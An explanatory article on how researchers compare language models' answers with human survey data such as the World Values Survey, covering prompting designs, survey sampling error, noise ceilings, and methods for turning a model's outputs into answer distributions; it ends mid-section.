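# Comparing the Values of AI Systems with Human Survey Data

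## What is being compared with what

The World Values Survey has recorded people's values and beliefs since 1981. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports that interviewers questioned 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories for the survey's seventh round, between 2017 and 2022, on topics including trust, religion, work, migration and politics. Since about 2022, researchers have put questions from this and similar surveys to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the models' answers with those of people in particular countries or social groups.

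People usually repeat the findings as short claims, such as "the model's values are closest to those of the United States" or "the model can replace a sample of Japanese respondents." These two claims sound alike but rest on quite different comparisons, so good evidence for one may be no evidence for the other.

### Why researchers turned to surveys

Unlike the questions in most tests of language models, a question about whether divorce is justifiable has no correct answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) treat every response to such a question, even a refusal, as reflecting an opinion, and try to find out whose it is. They built their test set, OpinionQA, from American opinion polls because experts choose the topics and refine the wording, multiple-choice questions fit easily into a prompt, and pollsters already have answers from thousands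 of people, along with their age, party and education. In the researchers' view, a model reflects the opinions of the people who helped make it rather than having opinions of its own.

The method also drew on two other lines of work from 2022 and 2023, one of which scored models on political tests. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes a German example, the Wahl-O-Mat. Before an election, voters mark a few dozen political statements with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", and the website matches them with the parties, which have responded to the same statements. Anyone can give a model such statements and obtain a political position for it. According to Santurkar and colleagues, Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Hartmann and colleagues in 2023 found that models took strong positions typical of the political left on gun rights and on the political compass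 test. But these tests rely on a scoring key or a set of party programmes rather than a sample of people, so they can place a model left of centre without showing how many citizens, or which ones, would have answered the same way.

The other line of research used models as stand-ins for survey respondents. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of Americans and treated its replies as a virtual sample, a procedure they named silicon sampling. The evidence since then is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which models reproduced some outcomes faithfully, while other studies found that they distorted groups. Political tests are meant to measure the model's own leaning, whereas in silicon sampling the description of the respondent should override it. Both aims carried over into survey comparisons,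 which caused much of the confusion in the field.

### From many answers to one distribution

One question in the World Values Survey asks whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue entry of the International Household Survey Network, lists the American answers from 2017. Of 2,596 respondents, 1,028 chose trust, 1,559 chose caution and 9 gave no answer. Leaving out those 9, as researchers commonly do, about 40% chose trust and 60% chose caution. These percentages are the American sample's *answer distribution*, the share of answers that each option received. When a study uses the answers of a defined population as the reference for a model, those answers are the study's *human baseline*.

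The catalogue warns that raw counts are not population figures. A sample may contain too many pensioners or too few people without a degree, so survey organisations give each respondent a weight to correct for this. Santurkar and colleagues write the calculation as

D(q) = Σ w(h) · F(h, q),

where F(h, q) is the answer of person h to question q, entered as 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others, and w(h) is that person's weight. The weights add up to one. With equal weights the formula gives the plain percentages above, which are good enough for an example.

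Countries differ widely on whether most people can be trusted. In Iraq in 2018, 132 of 1,200 respondents (11%) said they can, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023). Our World in Data (2024) reports over 60% for the Nordic countries, around 26% for France and Italy, and as little as 5% for Colombia and Peru.

When a survey reports that 40% of Americans answered "trust", the figure comes from counting answers, one from each person. A language model has no population of respondents to count, so researchers have to construct an answer distribution for it. They can do this in several ways because of how models produce text.

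### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Strictly, it works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the system picks one of these words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called *sampling*, and it would produce "all" in about 44 runs out of 100. The system can also take the most probable word every time, which is called *greedy decoding* and always produces the same continuation from the same text.

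A setting called *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. The model first computes a score s(w) for every candidate word w. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides give the formula that turns scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidate words w′. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. A lower T enlarges the lead of the favourite, and a higher T shrinks it. Suppose that a model, at T = 1, has a 60% chance of answering "careful" and a 40% chance of answering "trust". At T = 0.7, a common choice in survey studies, "careful" rises to 64%. At T = 0.5 it reaches 69%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%. At T = 2 it drops to 55%. Nothing in the model has changed between these runs, yet only at T = 1 does it reproduce the American figures.

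Researchers can measure a model's answers without sampling by labeling the options A and B, ending the text where the label should follow, and reading the probabilities of the two letters. If A has 0.36, B has 0.54 and all other continuations total 0.10, they discard the 0.10 and rescale the rest to 0.40 and 0.60. The results are *option probabilities*, the measure that Santurkar and colleagues used. Researchers get *sampled answers* by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer. More recently, they have also asked the model what percentage of a population would choose each option, which gives *stated shares*.

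Whether the three agree depends a good deal on the kind of model. Training on large amounts of text produces a *base model*, which can only continue the text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and often on human ratings of its answers as well. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*, the kind used in chatbots. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which such a model's sampled answers differed from the shares it stated. It gave the same answer in all 200 calls, but when asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave the correct split of 70 to 30.

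### One survey question, three comparisons

Researchers compare models with survey data to find out which people a model's default answers resemble, whether the model can reproduce the answers of a named group, or whether it can predict how a particular person answered. They can use the trust question for all three purposes, but each requires a different prompt (the text given to the model) and a different test of success.

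**Default resemblance** is measured with *default prompting*, in which the researcher presents the trust question and its two options without saying whose view is wanted. If the model gives the trust option a probability of 40%, it is close to the United States on this question, well above Iraq and well below the Nordic countries. A model may match a country on one question by chance, so studies average over dozens or hundreds. There is no pass mark. Santurkar and colleagues call their test a probe and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise, because a close match with some groups may be undesirable.

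A prompt that names no group does not necessarily elicit a model's default answer. In the no-country condition of *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), four recent models had to state how answers would be distributed in "a population of adults", which produces a description of people in general. In the no-profile condition of Zhao and colleagues, the model invents a background for a "Person X" and then answers for that person. Both conditions are sensible baselines for their own studies, but neither gives the model's default answer to the trust question.

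In **group reproduction**, the researcher names a country or social group in the prompt, which is called *group prompting*. Santurkar and colleagues gave the group membership as the answer to an earlier survey question, gave it in a short biographical statement, or told the model to pretend to be a member. For the trust question, the instruction might be to answer as an Iraqi would, and the target is then the Iraqi distribution of 11% to 89%. A model that answers "careful" every time matches the majority view but misses one Iraqi in nine. If it did the same when told to answer as an American, it would miss two Americans in five.

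A model succeeds here if its answers are close to those of the named group, whatever its default answers are. Daryani and colleagues placed their models on a map with two value dimensions, built from ten survey indicators that include the trust question. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map. When no country was named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest surveyed position. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

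In **individual prediction**, the researcher gives the model a real respondent's profile and compares the model's answer with that person's. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) did this with six current models and the profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents. It asked the models to answer a question about life satisfaction "as that person would most likely answer it". Other studies have the model speak in the first person, as if it were the respondent. For the trust question, the profile might describe a married woman of 52 with a secondary education in a small Ohio town, and the model's answer would be correct only if it matched hers.

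The obvious way to score a model is by the percentage of people whose answers it predicts correctly, but that percentage is only meaningful next to a baseline. Guessing "careful" for everybody is right for 60% of the Americans and 89% of the Iraqis who answered, so a model that scores 85% in Iraq is less accurate than that guess. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) therefore compares four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On World Values Survey questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup table.

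Part of the difficulty is that demographic profiles reveal little about how a person will answer. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a statistical model trained on demographic traits alone predicted 47.0% of answers correctly, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. A person's answers to other questions were far more informative. *Aplaud* (2026) uses a person's earlier answers to predict new ones. This is a different task from predicting answers by age, sex and country, so a good result would not show that group prompting works.

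One simulator can be better than another at reproducing a group's distribution of answers but worse at predicting what each member will say. If 40% of Americans answer "trust" and 60% answer "careful", a simulator that assigns those answers at random in the same proportions matches the national distribution exactly but gets only about 52% of individuals right (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). A simulator that answers "careful" for everyone gets 60% of individuals right, but its distribution includes no trusting Americans. Which one is better depends on whether the researcher wants to reproduce the group or predict its members.

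Some studies mix individual prediction with comparison of distributions. Zhao and colleagues asked what "Person X", with a given country, type of settlement and education, would answer, which looks like individual prediction, but they then pooled the answers and scored the distribution. On the trust question, GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, missed the human share by 20 percentage points without profiles and by 6 points with them. Neither figure measures how many individuals it got right. They also ran the profile prompts at a temperature of zero, where two people with identical profiles should receive identical answers, so the model's distribution could not reflect disagreement among similar people.

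Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, assessed country averages and individual answers separately, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a profile of gender, age and birth year raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Prediction of individuals within a country stayed close to zero in every condition. Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, with no language model involved, came closer to the real national figures than the simulations did. Wang tested only two small models from 2024, and current systems may well do better on the country averages. There is less reason to expect improvement for individuals, because Chen and colleagues tested four models, ranging from a small open one to Claude Sonnet 4.6,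 and the more capable ones did not overcome the problem.

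## The human baseline and its own errors

When a model's answers differ from a country's survey results by ten points, part of the gap may come from errors in the survey. A human baseline is an estimate based on the people a survey organisation reached who agreed to answer. Its quality depends on the survey, and six surveys supply most of the data.

### Six sources of human answers

The World Values Survey covers the most countries, though papers give different figures for its size. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a page of the German social science archive, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for the completed seventh round. The 94,728 that Zhao and colleagues report comes from an earlier version of the file. The final update, in April 2024, added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Zhao and colleagues also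 write that they kept 93,728 people, but their table adds up to 93,278, so they probably swapped two digits in that figure and perhaps in the overall total too. Larger numbers usually include a sister survey, the European Values Study, as does the "over 129,000" in the World Values Survey's 2020 announcement of the round's first data release.

*World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues) defines the target population as everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality or language. Most countries must reach an effective sample size of 1,200, small ones 1,000, and large and diverse ones 1,500. The effective sample size is the number of people in a simple random sample that would give equally precise results. Most interviews take place face to face, and the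 national teams supply the weights.

The European Social Survey covers people aged 15 and over and has stricter sampling rules. Participants are selected at random at every stage, and interviewers may not replace people who refuse. The main file for 2023/24 covers 30 countries, according to *Final release of Round 11 data*. The survey relied on hour-long interviews at home until the pandemic and is now phasing them out. In Round 12 (2025/26), a random half of each country's sample talks to an interviewer and the other half fills in a web or paper form, and from Round 13 everyone will use a form, according to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection*.

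Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs two of the six. Its American Trends Panel, from which Santurkar and colleagues took their questions, is a standing group of adults whom Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. Pew weights their answers by gender, race, ethnicity, party, education and other characteristics (Pew Research Center, 2026). A typical round, in the last week of August 2026, had 5,166 respondents (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). The Global Attitudes Survey covers other countries each spring through telephone, face-to-face and online interviews (Pew Research Center, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, 2026). In 2026 it included 42,151 adults in 36 countries (News Times, *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies*, 2026).

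The research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has run the General Social Survey since 1972, questioning a few thousand American adults at a time. Interviews were mainly face to face until the pandemic, and the survey has used a mix of methods since. It publishes weights to adjust for selection and non-response. The International Social Survey Programme sets a common questionnaire on one topic a year. National teams put it to adults in their own countries and weight the responses in their own ways. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects ten of these questionnaires from 2012 to 2021, covering 481,629 respondents in total and 25 to 39 countries for each topic.

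### Who ends up in the sample

Some people have no chance of being in the data. In South Korea the World Values Survey left out Jeju Island because, by its account, less than 1% of the population lives there. In Argentina it sampled only citizens, although the international definition of the survey population disregards citizenship. The problem is more serious in India, where GESIS lists Hindi as the only interview language. National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, but most Indians have a mother tongue other than Hindi. The "Indian" baseline that a model fails to match may therefore reflect the views of Hindi speakers.

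*Sampling error* comes next: a different random draw of people would have given a slightly different percentage. For a share p and an effective sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 10,091 people and an even split, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. Pew reported 1.4 points for a survey of exactly that size in May 2026, in *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), which implies an effective sample of roughly 4,900. Unequal chances of selection and unequal weights reduce the effective sample to about half the actual one, so using the full 10,091 in the formula overstates how precise the baseline is.

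A larger sample does not fix non-response. In the August round, 92% of the panel members Pew contacted took part, but the response rate is 3% when it also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't on the topic being measured. To check for this, Pew runs a separate survey with a 30% response rate, which provides benchmarks for political and religious affiliation (SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (2026) describes the method). Most questions about values have no such benchmark.

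Weighting partly corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that graduates make up 20% of a country but 30% of its sample, and that 60% of graduates and 35% of everyone else say most people can be trusted. The raw result is 42.5% (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 35). Giving each graduate a weight of 0.67 and everyone else 1.14 restores the true proportions and lowers the result to 40%. The European Social Survey's *Weighting* describes the same correction using age, gender, education and region, after a first step that corrects for unequal chances of selection. Weighting works only if the graduates who answered resemble those who did not.

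Weights can also become extreme. In the sixth round of the World Values Survey they ranged from 0.05 to 22.8, according to IHSN's *Weight (V258)*, so one respondent could count about 450 times as much as another. But ignoring weights can distort the baseline too. For their test set, Zhao and colleagues drew five answers from each of 46 combinations of continent, education and type of settlement. Pooling these answers gives rural Oceanians with a degree the same influence as urban Asians with a degree, so the resulting baseline does not represent any actual population.

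### From an opinion to a recorded answer

People tend to give an interviewer the answer that makes a good impression, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. The European Social Survey lists a reduction in this bias as one advantage of forms that people fill in alone. Its twelfth round allows an unusually clean comparison because respondents were randomly assigned to an interviewer or a form. In *You Get How You Ask For*, Verdoes compared the two halves on 96 questions, using more than 15,000 respondents in 13 countries. On average, the answers differed significantly. The size of the difference varied by theme, and the themes with the largest differences varied by country, so no single correction would work for every theme and country. Some of the difference may come from who responded rather than from the interviewer's presence, since forms also tend to attract younger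 and more educated respondents.

The World Values Survey mixes methods within one round, which matters for comparisons with models. Americans answered online or by telephone, the Dutch online and the Japanese by post, while Iraqis spoke to an interviewer. If a model's answers on a sensitive question such as homosexuality or divorce are closer to the Dutch results than to the Iraqi ones, that may be partly because the Dutch answered in private. The size of this effect is unknown. I expect it to be small compared with the real differences between these countries, but it biases the comparison in one direction.

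Other distortions come from habits of answering. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, a habit called *acquiescence*. If 10% of a sample does this and everyone else agrees with either "men make better political leaders" or its opposite, but not both, agreement with the two statements will total 110%. Survey designers detect the habit by including statements worded in both directions. *Response styles* also differ between countries. People in some countries favour the ends of a scale and people in others favour the middle, so two populations with the same opinions can produce different answer distributions.

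Translation can change a survey question, and even when the translation is accurate, people in different countries may understand the question differently. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) found that respondents in many countries take "most people" to include strangers, but that those in Confucian countries such as China tend to think of a narrower circle. A high trust figure in China is therefore not quite comparable to the same figure in Sweden.

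### Measurement invariance

Researchers have a formal test for this problem when several questions are supposed to measure one underlying attitude. They model the answer x of a person in country g as

x = τ(g) + λ(g) · η + ε,

where η is the person's attitude, λ(g) is how strongly the question responds to that attitude in the country, τ(g) is the country's starting level on the question, and ε is random error. *Measurement invariance* means that the question works in the same way in every group. Its weakest form requires only that the same questions belong together everywhere. If the λ's are also equal, researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as age or income. To compare country averages they need equal τ's as well. Suppose two countries are equally tolerant of divorce but custom in one of them lifts every answer by a point on the ten-point scale. The averages then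 differ by a point with no difference in attitude behind it.

The World Values Survey's best-known scales do badly on these tests. In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, Alemán and Woods (2016) examined the scales behind the survey's cultural map and a related index of emancipative values, and found them comparable only within a limited set of rich democracies.

The survey's defenders argue that the test can fail even if people understand the questions as intended. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, point out that when nearly everyone in a country chooses the lowest option on a scale, answers vary little and the correlations between questions shrink. They add that the country averages still predict outside facts such as the level of democracy, which would be odd if the scales measured nothing comparable.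 Meuleman and colleagues (2022) replied in the same journal that biased averages can still correlate strongly with outside facts.

Both sides have a point, and how much invariance a comparison with a model needs depends on the claim. A correlation across countries supports their rough order on a scale but provides little evidence about the exact distances between them. Testing whether a model reproduces the answers that Iraqis gave doesn't require invariance, since the test compares answers with answers, but concluding that a model's *values* are nearer to Sweden's than to Iraq's requires a good deal of it.

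### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model can't get a perfect score, because it would be compared with a sample rather than the whole population. If exactly 40% of Americans would answer "trust" and a model predicts 40%, the share in a sample of n people will still differ from that prediction by about 0.8 · √(p(1 − p)/n) on average, where p is the true share. For the 2,587 valid American answers in the World Values Survey, this comes to 0.8 percentage points. The *noise ceiling* is the expected score of a perfect model, given this sampling noise.

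Nobody knows the true share, so researchers estimate the noise by splitting the sample at random into two halves and comparing them. Here the halves would differ by about 1.5 points on average, which is twice the error of the full sample, because each half contains fewer people and both have sampling error. A study is therefore too lenient if it scores its model against the full sample but treats the raw difference between halves as the best a model can do.

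For small groups the noise becomes large:

| People in the group | Example | Average miss of a perfect model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,587 | The full American sample | 0.8 |
| 1,200 | The minimum for most countries | 1.1 |
| 120 | City dwellers in the test set of Zhao and colleagues | 3.6 |
| 50 | A small minority in a national survey | 5.5 |
| 15 | One country in a *SocioBench* questionnaire | 10 |
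| 5 | One demographic group in the test set of Zhao and colleagues | 17 |

These figures assume simple random samples and a true share of 40%. For weighted samples, the effective sample size replaces n, and the sampling errors are larger.

Suppose a survey includes 1,200 people from the majority and 50 from a religious minority, that 40% of each group would say "trust", and that the model's figure is 40% for both. Sampling error will make the model appear to miss the majority by about 1 point on average and the minority by more than 5, so it will seem to represent the minority far worse. Averaging over a hundred questions does not help, because distances are never negative and so cannot cancel out. Researchers can avoid this by computing a separate ceiling for each group, or by drawing equally small samples from the large groups before comparing.

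An overall result can also look stable when its parts are not. Wang and colleagues used 500 respondents per questionnaire, an average of 13 to 20 per country. When they doubled and quadrupled the sample, one model's overall accuracy hardly changed (34.21%, 34.28% and 34.32%). This is good evidence that the overall figure is stable, but not that a single country's answer distribution is, since that still rests on about 15 people.

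### Old data, published data and AI-written answers

The American interviews for the seventh round of the World Values Survey ended on 31 May 2017, so a model released in autumn 2026 is compared with answers more than nine years old. Dates also vary by country within the round. Interviewers worked in Iran in March and April 2020, as the pandemic began, and in India in June 2023. Political opinions tend to change faster than basic values. Foreign views of the United States, for example, worsened within the first year of Donald Trump's second term, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026). On such questions, a model exposed to recent news may match current opinion better than the baseline does, and score lower as a result. Wang and colleagues, whose questions on the family date from 2012, acknowledge that fixed data cannot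 track such changes. The eighth round of the survey should provide newer data; the University of Michigan gives its planned dates as 2024 to 2026.

A second problem is that the survey results may be in models' training data. Anyone can download the World Values Survey without registration, and Zhao and colleagues put more than 20 million pairs of questions and real answers online, including those they had reserved for testing. Developers who collect text from the web may include these files or, more probably, the many articles that report their percentages. This matters little for default prompting, since having the Iraqi figures in its training data gives a model no reason to answer like an Iraqi, but it matters a lot for group prompting. A model may reproduce the published Iraqi distribution from memory and still fail on a question that nobody has yet asked Iraqis. The direct test is to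 use answers collected after the model's training ended, and Pew's 2026 surveys are recent enough for many current systems.

AI-written answers can also contaminate surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that kept to an invented biography and passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or fake participants. The experiment showed that such answers can get through, but it did not measure how many already do. The risk is greatest in online panels that pay participants and let anyone join. Pew's panel is better protected because people cannot sign themselves up, and face-to-face interviews are safer still. The European Social Survey loses some of that safety by moving to web forms, though people drawn at random for a single survey have little reason to automate their answers. If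 AI-written answers did spread through a baseline, models would match it better without becoming any more like people.

### Guidance on human baselines

Guidance for AI evaluation has so far dealt mostly with tests of ability, in which the human baseline comes from people attempting the same tasks as the model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 such baselines and found frequent weaknesses in how researchers chose participants and reported results. They offer a checklist that borrows from survey methodology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions under which they worked, and any differences between the human test and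 the model's.

Most of this applies to surveys, with changes. The definition of the population replaces qualifications, and the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-country surveys require full probability samples from comparable populations. A comparison with a model should also state the version of the data file, the dates, the language, the interview method, the weights and how people who gave no answer were treated. The American trust figures, for example, come from online and telephone interviews conducted in English between 28 April and 31 May 2017. They are unweighted and based on 2,587 valid answers, with 9 left out. A perfect model would be expected to miss them by 0.8 points.

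## How one model is turned into a distribution of answers

The 2,587 Americans behind the trust figures gave a distribution of answers because they differ from one another. A language model is a single system, so any spread in its answers comes from the probabilities it computes, from random sampling, or from differences between prompts. The researcher decides which of these to use, and that decision can matter more than the choice of model. In one comparison from 2024, GPT-4 came second of sixteen entries with one method and last with another.

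### Option probabilities

Reading option probabilities takes one call per question, and there is no sampling error because nothing is sampled.

The method needs token probabilities, and many companies restrict access to them. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, could not apply it to two Claude models because Anthropic's interface returned no probabilities. OpenAI's interface returns them only for the 20 most likely tokens, according to Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, so an unlikely option may get no probability. Long lists of options also make the method harder to use. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) covers a distribution over 300 airports, whose three-letter codes can take several tokens each, and estimates that each distribution would take 300 to 900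 passes through the model.

Even with full access, the next token may not be an answer, because a chatbot may begin with "My answer is". If "My" has a probability of 95%, the letters A and B share at most the remaining 5%, and rescaling makes their probabilities add up to 100%. The result looks like any other distribution, even though the model would rarely have started its reply with either letter.

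Instruction-tuned models also tend to put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Meister and colleagues showed this by telling a model how often a biased coin landed heads and asking it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to the options were far from the stated rate. When the same model wrote out 30 flips in a row, or stated the odds, it came much closer.

### Sampled answers

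Sampling works with any chatbot, and researchers often put a different respondent profile in each prompt. But a precise estimate takes many calls. If a model answers "trust" 40% of the time, an estimate from 20 calls would be off by about 9 percentage points on average, one from 100 calls by 4, and one from 1,000 calls by a little over 1.

The bigger problem is that repeated calls may return the same answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked GPT-4o 20 opinion questions under five profiles, repeating each combination of question and profile 50 times. All 50 answers were identical in 57% of the combinations, and more than 90% of the answers were identical in 80% of them. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

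In some of the study's tests, the top answer scored 14 points above the runner-up, which makes the runner-up about a million times less likely. Raising the temperature does little to offset a gap this large. At a temperature of 2, the highest the interface allows, the runner-up would still appear only about once in 1,100 calls. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17.

Much of the problem comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The developers of OLMo 2 released a version from every stage of training, so the study could measure the error at each stage. It used *total variation*, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make two distributions equal. Total variation was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of three later stages, to 0.44. In another model family, further training on text without instructions did not have this effect.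 Base models were better samplers but still not reliable.

Some researchers avoid the repetition by asking for many answers in one reply. Each new answer then depends on the earlier ones, which lets the model balance the list but means the answers are no longer independent draws. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 generate batches of 200 invented Americans. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the batches left out small groups such as Native Americans. At a temperature of 1 they included these groups, but in the paper's example 21% of the invented people were Black, compared with 12% in the census.

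### Stated shares

Asking a model to state the share for each answer takes a single call and doesn't require access to its probabilities. Current chatbots produce this format easily, though some small models from 2023 and 2024 did not.

The method's weakness is that it produces no individual respondents, so a researcher cannot check whether the simulated people who trust others also trust the government, or ask them a follow-up question. There is also a greater risk that the model will repeat memorized survey results, because it is prompted for the same kind of percentage that appears in survey reports.

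### Refusals and written reasoning

Models sometimes decline to answer, and studies usually leave these refusals out of the distribution. Suppose a model refuses in 70 of 100 calls, agrees in 21 and disagrees in 9. Without the refusals, its distribution is 70% agree and 30% disagree, the same as for a model that always answered and agreed 70% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues therefore report refusals separately, as the probability of the refusal option divided by the total for all options. Ahnert and colleagues count invalid answers as wrong when they score individuals, and when they score groups they exclude any set-up in which more than 10% of answers are invalid. Missing answers also influenced which model Zhou and colleagues used. They stayed with GPT-3.5 partly because GPT-4 left many values missing.

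Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which complicates the reading of option probabilities. The probability of an answer a is then

P(a) = Σ P(r) · P(a | r),

where r is a possible reasoning text and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose that 70% of the texts a model might write argue for agreement, and that the final letter nearly always follows the argument. A researcher who reads the letter's probability after a single text will find almost 100% or almost 0%, never 70%. Recovering the 70% takes many reasoning texts, and the method loses its main advantage, the single call.

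Having a model reason before it answers does not seem to restore the missing spread. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans chose instant noodles under various promotions. The average distance from the human answers across ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 0.264 with no written reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. The researchers suspect that a written argument commits the model to one conclusion. The differences are small, though, and the survey is narrow. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent effect in two reasoning models, and *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference between direct and reasoned answers.

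### Experiments that compare the methods

Meister and colleagues ran the best-known comparison, with five models that are now old. They used 100 contested questions from American polls, 100 from international surveys, and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to reproduce the answers of named groups, such as Democrats or women. Half of the set-ups only named the group, while the other half also showed the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the human answers, so lower is better.

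| Model | Stated shares | 30 answers in one reply | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The option probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same share, which would have scored 0.363. Part of the error in the middle column comes from the short list, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115. Adjusting the temperature reduced the error of GPT-4's option probabilities to 0.273, but the researchers chose the temperature that best fitted the human answers, which can't be done when predicting answers that don't exist yet.

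In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (March 2026), Gong, Sanders and Schneier compared stated shares with repeated single answers on a larger scale. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 question-group pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as "an individual selected at random" from the group, writing a one-sentence justification each time. In a separate call, it stated the whole distribution of the group's answers.

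The stated shares were closer than the repeated answers to the human answers in 1,299 of the 1,680 pairs (77%). Their average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of the repeated answers was 0.107 higher. The repeated answers had far too little spread, largely because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. Their standard deviation was on average 0.42 below the human one, while that of the stated shares was 0.04 above it. The exceptions were cases where nearly everyone in a group agreed, so the stated shares overstated the disagreement and 20 identical answers were closer to the human ones.

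The study tested one small model at a single temperature. The survey data came out seven months before the model's training data ended, so the model could have seen results broken down by group. Gong and colleagues think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that stated shares did better than simulated people even when the simulated people had the profiles of the actual Pew respondents. This addresses the objection that such comparisons may simulate the wrong people. In the main test, with 100 questions, the error was 0.22 for stated shares and 0.46 for 100 simulated people. Changing the wording and the order of the options from call to call cut the error for simulated people by about a fifth. But shuffling also pulls answers towards an even split, so some of that improvement may have little to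 do with what people think.

Stated shares do not always work best. Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods on ten open models, with 32 million simulated answers. Compared with option probabilities, stated shares cut the error for groups by 0.22 and 0.30 in two German elections, but the gain for the 2016 American election was not statistically significant. For predicting individuals, making the model choose one valid option generally worked better. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution, but that models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it stated shares. Part of the gap between stating and sampling therefore seems to come from how developers train chatbots.

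### What "agrees 70% of the time" can mean

Suppose a study reports that a model agrees with a statement 70% of the time. The figure could describe how strongly one respondent leans towards agreement, the share of a simulated crowd that agrees, or the share of people the model estimates would agree.

**One uncertain respondent.** The split between answers depends on the temperature setting, which is a problem for this reading. A temperature of T raises the odds at temperature 1 to the power 1/T, so a 70/30 split at 1 becomes about 84/16 at 0.5 and about 60/40 at 2. If 70% were the strength of the model's leaning, it should not change with a setting that leaves the model itself unchanged.

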